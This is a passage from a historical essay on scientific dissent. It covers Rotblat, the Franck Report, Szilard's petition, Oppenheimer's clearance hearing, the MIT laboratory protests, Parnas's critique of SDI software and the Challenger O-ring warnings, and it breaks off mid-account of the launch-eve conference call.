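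The agents had put dates on the conversations they reported, so Rotblat could prove that many of the details were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials also threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box holding all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York, and he never recovered it.

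Most of this account rests on Rotblat's memory forty years later. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, notes that the story seems not to have been public before 1985, and thinks it is more complicated than the usual version, in which a scientist leaves out of strong ethical conviction. The cover story makes the account hard to check, because any 1944 record that gave a family reason for his departure would be consistent with either motive. Rotblat's wife really was in Poland, so he may have had both.

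Rotblat also tried to explain why so few others left. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide.

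Anyone who acted on either of the first two reasons, by waiting for the test or for the end of the war, would speak too late to influence the first use of the bomb.

Secrecy probably also kept people on the project. Rotblat learned in late 1944, perhaps through Chadwick, that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme, but a group of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the European war. Some who might have left may not have known that their reason for staying had gone. Rotblat's example could not encourage them either, because he was forbidden to explain why he left. The academic scientists who refused military work in 1969 and 1985 could do so in public.

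### The objections of 1945

In spring 1945 an Interim Committee under Secretary of War Henry Stimson was considering how to use the bomb. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. On 2 June Compton briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago site, on the committee's findings. The briefing set off a burst of activity there, according to Atomic Archive, and nine days later seven scientists under the physicist James Franck completed a report.

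*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because scientists elsewhere understood the basic physics and other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) America would be especially vulnerable in an arms race because so much of its industry and population was packed into a few cities. Its best protection was an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement required.

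The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

They also argued that if international control proved unattainable, the government should postpone even a demonstration, because revealing the bomb would start the arms race and the United States could use the delay to extend its lead. Much of their case thus appealed to national interest. They did not claim authority on policy, but they said they knew of a danger that almost nobody else knew about.

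This objection reached the government. Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June, and Stimson asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016). On 16 June the panel replied that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though it told the committee that other scientists disagreed. In its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (1945), the panel also wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it raised, although the panel's advice was itself a judgement on a military question.

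Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, was the objector closest to the decision. He sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its recommendation to use the bomb without warning. Gest, drawing on the historian Alice Kimball Smith, reports that Bard also argued to President Truman in person that the naval blockade had made a full invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had thought carefully about the invasion.

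In July Compton had the Chicago staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 secret votes from about two thirds of the academic staff in the participating sections.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
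| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army's district engineer for the project, cited these figures in a letter to Groves on 25 July as evidence that the scientists generally supported the army's plans. In a later book he added the top two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows in 1960 and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both sums are correct, and they differ because the ballot never defined a "military demonstration", which could have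 meant an attack on a naval base or an explosion over open country. Nichols's reading is weaker because 85% of voters did not choose the option that put military effectiveness first.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, wanted to put the moral case to Truman directly. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein that got Roosevelt interested in atomic weapons. The first version of his petition, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, dated 3 July 1945, drew 59 signatures. He then softened it to win more support. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and said that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence.

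In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They accepted that atomic attacks might be militarily effective and that the country might be forced to make them.

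Seventy people signed the Chicago petition, according to Gene Dannen, who transcribed it. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner, the director of the biology division, and many junior chemists and research assistants. At Oak Ridge, at least 67 more signed a separate petition asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Gest found about 152 signatures on three petitions in the archives, though he counted 67 rather than 70 for Chicago.

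More people might have signed Szilard's petition if they had been able to. Because the work was compartmentalised, many workers did not know they were making a bomb, as the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out. The army stopped the petition circulating at Oak Ridge, arguing that it implied a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving way, although the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that he had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

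Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave the Chicago petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves and recommended forwarding the papers to the president "with the proper comments", partly to keep the scientists' political activity within approved channels. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the Hiroshima bombing. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in the secret file, and Truman never saw them.

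Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, gave the reasons in a memorandum the following year. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was abroad. The point about the panel is unconvincing. Its four members had rejected the Franck Report's main proposal a month before the petition was finished, and it was not their role to speak for the petition's signers.

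Delivering the petition might have changed nothing. Gest, who signed the Oak Ridge text, agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project's momentum was too great by 1945. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected to alter events, but wanted the scientists to go on record. When he tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained that readers might otherwise infer that there had been dissent in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

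Groves also looked for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July 1945, while the petition was circulating, he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had said at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995) writes in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that any disclosure of secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

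The other signers had less protection. Two later lists in the army's files sort them into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date they left the project. Dannen plausibly infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but he cites no order to do so. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many could not get security clearance, and others did not want to continue.

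### DuPont and the one-dollar fee

The chemical company DuPont had much more bargaining power than any of the scientists. Groves wanted it to build and run the plants that would make plutonium for the bomb, and told it in late 1942 that no other company could do the job. OSTI's *DuPont Company* says executives doubted that the process would work and did not want to give up scarce engineers. According to the Nuclear Museum, Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager who later became its president, said that accepting became a "patriotic duty" once the company knew Roosevelt wanted the project.

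DuPont had made 40% of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it a merchant of death. To avoid the same charge, it agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government would own any patents and cover the company against losses. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and its president, Walter Carpenter, said it did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war.

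DuPont built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford, in Washington state. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay until 31 October 1946. Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". Robert Patterson, by then secretary of war, appealed to Carpenter to keep DuPont at Hanford, but Carpenter politely refused. General Electric took over in September 1946, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951).

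DuPont left on good terms because it had announced its intention at the start, finished the wartime job and given more than a year's notice. It did not leave out of a principled objection to making weapons, and another company continued the plutonium production. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build new plants for the hydrogen bomb programme, again for a dollar. Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, first asked for a letter from Truman confirming that the project was vital to national security. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company had been reluctant, partly because it feared the old label and partly because of three antitrust suits the government was pursuing against it. DuPont ran the resulting site, Savannah River in South Carolina, until 1989.

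### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

In 1945 Oppenheimer advised in favour of using the bomb and discouraged Szilard's petition. Four years later he chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the army's programme. The committee recommended against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman decided to go ahead.

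On 23 December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The letter came from Nichols, the same officer who had handled the petition and now the commission's general manager. Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, listed three kinds of allegation:

- Oppenheimer had associated with Communists and supported Communist front organisations, mostly before and during the war;
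- he had waited months to report a Soviet attempt to get information through his friend Haakon Chevalier, and had then at first refused to name Chevalier;
- he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, continued to do so after the government had decided to build it, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

The last charge treated Oppenheimer's advice to the government, and his influence on his colleagues, as a possible security problem. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he had one evening to choose between resigning and asking for a hearing. He replied that resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve the government. The hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954, and the board voted two to one against restoring his clearance.

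The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) confirmed the result on 29 June, citing "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his Communist associations. It said that it had attached no importance to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Its evidence on character was substantial. Oppenheimer had admitted under oath that he lied to an army intelligence officer about the Chevalier approach, and he had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

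The commission's case against Oppenheimer was less separate from the hydrogen bomb dispute than it claimed. One of its six examples of dishonesty was his testimony that the advisory committee had been "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, although an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him that he was unable to conclude that the country should hold back. The commission could fairly criticise Oppenheimer for leaving that out. But the government had also opened the case by accusing him of slowing the weapon's development, and an adviser who read the charges would have had good reason to hesitate before opposing another weapon.

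When Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, he could no longer see secret information, which ended his role as a government adviser on nuclear weapons. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Department vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) said that the commission had used a "flawed process" that broke its own regulations, and that evidence of bias had since come to light.

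## University scientists and military money: MIT in 1969 and missile defence in 1985

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could explain his refusal in public, which Rotblat had not been allowed to do when he left Los Alamos. A researcher on a missile project at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. In *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter printed in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) replied that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown how grave the consequences of supplying scientific information could be, and that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He acknowledged that the researcher could probably get the paper from the government, which owned it, so he called his protest "pro forma". He added that he did not expect to publish any future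 work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This was a stronger protest, because nobody else could supply work he had not yet published.

### MIT and its special laboratories

By the late 1960s Wiener's university was a large military supplier. Student critics calculated that MIT had held $94.9 million in Defense Department contracts in 1967, nearly half of it for classified work, and ranked 62nd among US defence contractors. Most of the military research took place in two "special laboratories". The Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly for the Air Force. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper had founded, designed guidance systems for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles and for the Apollo moon landings. According to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, the two laboratories accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million MIT spent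 on research in the 1969 financial year.

In January 1969 some MIT faculty and students began planning a one-day halt to research on 4 March, so that scientists could discuss their responsibilities to society. MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969) show that senior administrators were unsure who the sponsors were. There were two groups. The Science Action Coordinating Committee, which consisted mainly of students, opposed new missile defences, multiple warheads and chemical and biological weapons. It wanted to organise scientists into an "effective counterweight" to the military-industrial complex. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. They persuaded the administration to endorse a day of talks, which greatly weakened the planned strike, according to a review from the journal Science excerpted by Bunk, a history website. Students could go to the talks or strike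 on their own terms. Some other professors objected to any symbolic work stoppage that used MIT's name.

The critics disagreed about what was wrong. Radical students thought a university should do no research aimed at killing people. Moderates told Time that the laboratories' secrecy violated free inquiry, and that military work was drawing talent away from problems such as housing and pollution. Moving the secret work off campus would address the concern about free inquiry without stopping the missile work that the radical students opposed.

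MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review the two laboratories. AIP's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records*, a guide to the papers of the committee that followed the panel, quotes the panel's instructions to consider both MIT's "prime responsibility for education and research" and its service to the nation. In spring 1969 the panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratories and gradually convert them by starting new programmes on domestic and social problems, reducing their secret military work and turning some weapons projects away.

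Draper disagreed with the new policy and retired that October. He said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, "but why tear down what we've already built up?" According to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he also predicted that a shortage of civilian funding would lead some researchers to leave MIT for better-paid work elsewhere.

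The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson also warned the faculty that MIT might not find enough money for the conversion, and might then have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely. He announced that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for the Polaris and Poseidon missile guidance systems, and that a standing committee would advise him on new contracts. MIT could lawfully decline to renew because it was only letting the contract expire.

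Some protesters did not believe MIT meant to convert anything. The November Action Coalition, a radical group, obtained a private memorandum to Johnson from Charles Miller, the Instrumentation Laboratory's new director, and said it proved that the conversion plans were "nothing but a fraud". Miller strongly denied this (Sternhell, 1969, *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*).

The coalition was right to doubt that the weapons work would end, whatever MIT intended. In 1970, about a year after the March protest, MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. The laboratory kept its staff when it became an independent non-profit company in 1973, and it continued to supply the Navy, designing the guidance for Trident, the missile that replaced Poseidon on American submarines. The Lincoln Laboratory stayed with MIT and continued its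 defence research.

Conversion failed mainly because no civilian customer would pay on the same scale. The Navy had a budget for missile guidance, but no city or federal housing agency had a comparable one for engineers who specialised in gyroscopes. NASA, which had been the laboratory's big civilian customer, was spending less as the Apollo programme wound down. MIT could have closed the laboratory, but that would have put its staff out of work and probably sent many of them to other defence contractors.

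Separating the laboratory from MIT solved the problem for those who thought secret weapons work had no place in a university, but it may have made matters worse for those who opposed the weapons themselves. While MIT owned the laboratory, the university's president and his committee could turn down a contract, and students could pressure them. After 1973 the university had no say in which contracts the laboratory accepted.

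### Parnas's case against the missile defence software

Many academic scientists doubted that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could work, which gave them another reason to reconsider military money. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, would study a defence that used sensors and weapons in space and on the ground to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to detect the launch, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

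In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI invited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing problem at $1,000 a day. Parnas was an American citizen who had consulted for the Navy for more than a decade and had helped write the software for one of its attack aircraft. He resigned on 28 June after the panel's first meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the SDI office.

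In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) set out his reasons in eight short essays. He wrote that he did not object to weapons or military research in general, and that he based his conclusion on the characteristics of this project.

He begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In an analogue system, such as a simple electrical circuit, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can test a few points and calculate what happens between them. A digital system with only a few possible states lacks this continuity, but engineers can test every state. Software has far too many states to test them all, and a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They release a program once they are finding new errors at an acceptably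 low rate, then correct it as users run into more.

Parnas thought that missile defence made this process impossible, for six reasons:

- the programmers would not know how the enemy's missiles and decoys behaved until the battle began, and the enemy could change them on the day;
- an attack would disable parts of the network, and nobody could predict which parts would be left;
- nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it;
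- the battle would be too short for people to step in or correct the program;
- the computers would have to meet strict deadlines, although nobody could say in advance how much work they would have to do;
- the software would be larger than any yet written, and would combine many programs that different teams kept changing.

These problems were less severe in ordinary military software, but it still had faults. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to fix them, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Even minor changes to an aircraft's software went through long tests on the ground and in the air, and errors still appeared in combat.

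He then considered techniques that might make the project workable. Better software engineering would help, but his own work had shown its limits. Since 1977 he had led a Navy project to prove the best methods on a real aircraft program. The Navy had expected it to take two to four years, and it was still unfinished. It had shown that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built something similar before, which nobody had done in this case.

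The artificial intelligence of the time offered little help. Its programs mostly copied rules of thumb from human experts, and Parnas found that they failed unpredictably when a case fell outside the rules. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Programs that write other programs need a correct description of the task, and so do mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Every such proof that Parnas had seen covered fewer than 500 lines of code, a limit that reflected the tools of 1985. He also objected that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, and this specification would rest on guesses about an enemy trying to defeat the system, a problem that better tools would not solve.

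Parnas argued that the United States could never have good reason to trust the software, not that it would certainly fail. He thought this would make the defence useless for Reagan's purpose, since a president who could not rely on it would have to keep the nuclear weapons. He later told a congressional committee, "We cannot trust it", as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

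### The panel's reply

Commander James Offutt, the SDI official to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation, immediately conceded part of the argument, saying it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. But the office had asked the panel to find new ones, and Offutt was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

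The rest of the panel published its answer in December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that the hardware and software were within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years". It agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that there could be no full-scale test short of war, and that neither artificial intelligence nor program proofs would be enough. It also judged that the designs it had seen from defence contractors were unlikely to work, because they depended on excessively complicated software.

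The panel proposed redesigning the whole system so that the software could be simpler. The contractors had planned to coordinate every sensor and weapon closely. The panel wanted to divide the sensors and weapons into battle groups that could mostly act alone, with central control kept for a few functions such as the authority to fire. It estimated that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases, for instance by stopping two weapons from shooting at the same target. A loosely connected system would lose that gain, but engineers could test one group and infer how the whole would perform.

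The panel compared this to the way the United States already judged its own nuclear missiles. Nobody had ever launched them all at once, but if one type had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80% of the missiles of that type to hit their targets in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

The comparison is valid only if the battle groups fail independently. Suppose each of 100 groups has an 80% chance of working. If their failures are unrelated, about 80 will work, and the chance of fewer than 70 working is under 1%. Now suppose all 100 run the same program, which has a flaw that a fifth of possible attacks would trigger. The average is still 80, but there is a 20% chance that none will work. Testing the groups one at a time could give the same 80% result in both situations.

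The panel knew about this danger. It wanted different teams to write different versions of the software, so that an error in one would not appear in all. But it called for research into whether programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes, and accepted that the idea would be weaker if they do. Parnas had already argued that redundant systems had succeeded only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience and where those failures were independent. An intelligent attacker would look for a weakness that all the groups shared.

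The two sides also had different standards of success, and a partly reliable defence might meet only the panel's. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally and asked whether the country could rely on the shield in place of its own nuclear weapons. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could make a Soviet planner less certain that an attack would succeed. It also thought a system built between 2000 and 2010 might let the country stop depending solely on the threat of retaliation.

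Other defenders of SDI questioned the critics' motives. A draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, *Statement on SDI* (1985), accused computer scientists who opposed the programme of "wishful thinking" for too readily believing that their science supported views they held for other reasons. This may have been true of some critics, but it describes Parnas poorly, since he had worked on weapons for years and his six reasons did not depend on his politics.

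In 1985 Parnas debated two of the panel's members, Charles Seitz and its chairman Danny Cohen, at MIT. In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a guide to teaching the case, Bowyer (2002) writes that Parnas essentially said nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer thinks Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz did not refute him. That seems fair for the system Reagan described. But Bowyer notes that by 2002 the government was planning to defend against a handful of missiles from a small state, and that engineers might handle so small an attack by building in a lot of spare capacity. He also points out that the technical question does not settle whether the programme was worthwhile. Some supporters say it helped break the Soviet Union, which tried to respond to it, and that could be true even if the shield would never have worked.

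### Taking money for a project one doubts

In his last essay, Parnas wrote that several colleagues had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it would pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest, given that the public and Congress were spending the money in the hope of a defence. He first said that he was not an expert on moral questions and offered no answer, but he ended the essay by calling the practice a "pretense" that had no justification.

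In his resignation letter, Parnas wrote that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" to offer. He soon became more definite. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, subtitled his account of the affair "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". A student summary at Stanford lists three rules he drew from it: professionals are responsible for their own actions, they cannot ignore moral questions, and they must make sure they are solving the real problem. Under the third rule, a researcher who takes SDI money for an interesting project in parallel computing, knowing it will not help stop missiles, has failed the client even if the research is excellent.

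Parnas also argued that the money was buying bad advice. He wrote that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software, and that all its members stood to profit if the programme continued. The second claim is hard to assess. The report lists eight members: four academics, two officials from the Office of Naval Research, an employee of a defence electronics company, and a retired general who worked for another firm. Several could hope for research grants or contracts, but the two officials had less obvious reasons to favour the programme.

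There is a reasonable case for the scientists who stayed. SDI was officially a research programme, meant to show a future president and Congress whether a defence was possible, and a scientist can honestly take money to investigate something that may not work. Seitz said in July 1985 that he was not convinced either way. He and the rest of the panel then published their doubts about the contractors' designs along with their more hopeful conclusion. Parnas's charge of dishonesty does not fit them well, though it does fit the scientists who had privately decided that the goal was impossible and let their sponsor believe otherwise.

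Many scientists seem to have welcomed SDI for the money without believing in Reagan's version of it. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that scientists who knew this version wasn't real had told him "time and again" that it was good for their laboratory or company. He had letters from old friends suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. This is his own account of private conversations, so it doesn't show how common the attitude was across the programme.

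Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts immediately after speaking out, but he did not. By 1987 he had decided that he did not want any more US military contracts, though he would still have considered work that made smaller countries safer. He had advantages that many objectors lack. As a professor he had another source of income, he had been on the panel for only a few weeks, and he could publish his essays because they contained nothing secret.

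### The pledge to refuse SDI funds

Other academics refused the money from the start. In spring 1985 the SDI office began recruiting university researchers and soon received about 3,000 enquiries, which it publicised as a sign of enthusiasm. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that participants would lend their university's name to a programme of doubtful scientific validity when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win support in Congress.

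The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and majorities of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, and Physics Today reported majorities in 59 physics research departments. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois who had helped start the campaign, later put the total at nearly 7,000. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, he counted 21 Nobel laureates among them and nearly 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 physics departments. These totals come from the organisers, who also decided which departments counted as research departments. Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that a similar British pledge had drawn 545 signatures from the 1,051 scientists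 in the departments it had reached by November 1986.

Signing the pledge put some scientists' funding at risk, but not everyone's. Elliott Lieb, a professor of physics and mathematics, said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and a younger colleague, Peter Meyers, said that other research funds were getting tight (*Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*). But a theorist who studied quarks had little prospect of getting SDI money. The number of signatures therefore shows how widely physicists disliked the programme, but is a much weaker guide to how many gave up a grant.

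The organisers mainly wanted to influence Congress and the public. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to avoid the money could have refused it quietly. In pledging publicly, the signers spoke both as experts and as citizens. Whether a shield could stop a massive attack is a technical question, and Kogut cited a poll in which 98% of National Academy of Sciences members in relevant fields thought it could not protect the population if the Soviets tried to overwhelm it. But his main reason for the boycott was that space weapons would make nuclear war more likely, which is a judgement about how governments behave.

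Jack Ruina objected to the boycott, although he had deep concerns about SDI's goals. He was an MIT professor who had been the university's vice president for the special laboratories during the 1969 protests. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged "extreme caution" about restricting university research or putting pressure on colleagues. The pledge bound only its signers, so it did not formally restrict anyone else. But in a department where most of the senior professors had signed, a young physicist without a permanent job might have hesitated to apply for SDI money.

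There is little evidence that the boycott slowed the research. In May 1986 the Los Angeles Times reported that both supporters and opponents of SDI thought the boycott was unlikely to cripple the programme (*Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). The office could fund the researchers who had enquired, or companies and government laboratories. In June 1986 a group of current and former employees of industrial and government laboratories, including the physics Nobel laureate Robert Wilson of Bell Labs, also expressed "serious concerns" about SDI in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, but they did not stop the programme from hiring.

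The critics had more hope of persuading Congress to cut the budget, and Kogut said the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. Congress did give SDI less than the administration wanted, but it was sceptical before the physicists organised. By July 1985, when the pledge had only just begun to circulate, Congress had already cut $400 million from one year's request and was expected to cut at least $700 million from the next. The physicists may have contributed to later cuts.

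## The Challenger launch: a contractor's engineers object

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the shuttle Challenger in freezing weather the next morning. They had one evening to object and needed their managers to pass the objection on, whereas Parnas could resign from an advisory panel and publish his reasons. Thiokol's managers first supported the engineers, then reversed the advice after NASA officials criticised it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

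A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned the participants within weeks. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes their testimony at length. The witnesses largely agree on the order of events, but not on how much pressure NASA applied.

### The seals and the cold

Thiokol shipped each booster motor in four segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each of the three joints between the segments. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the primary ring into place while the same pressure forced the joint open. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, believed that the backup would probably work if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds, but he was much less confident after that. Cold rubber is stiff and moves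 slowly, and he compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A cold primary ring might still be moving when the backup was no longer reliable.

He had evidence from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Afterwards he found jet-black grease between the rings, along 80 degrees of the circle in one booster and 110 degrees in the other. Hot gas had got past the primary seals. But some soot had also got past a seal on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F (24°C).

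NASA knew the joint was dangerous. Since December 1982 it had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a backup ring in another joint showed erosion, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, made the problem a formal constraint on launching. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In a memo from the summer of 1985, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly warned his managers that they risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

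Thiokol did not use its routine opportunities to object. On 9 January 1986 Joseph Kilminster, the vice president in charge of its booster work, certified in writing that Challenger's motors were ready to fly, without mentioning the O-rings. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) praised the engineers' attempt to postpone the launch, but pointed out that the company had a year of readiness reviews in which to set a minimum temperature.

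### The evening of 27 January

The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). When Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard how cold it would be, they alerted Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked NASA for a conference call and told his colleagues in Utah that this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

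The main call began at 8.45 pm, Florida time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA wait until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

NASA's officials argued that temperature did not explain the problem, because soot had got past a seal at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse. He said he couldn't put a number on his concern when asked, and that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24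 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April. He later said he did not believe the people in Utah had heard the remark about April.

The officials had some grounds for their criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that they told the commission the data "didn't hold together". The seals had not flown below 53°F, but tests had not shown that they failed at that temperature. McDonald could see why NASA questioned that limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F (4°C), the lowest temperature for which he thought anyone had claimed the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold, whatever happened to the seals.

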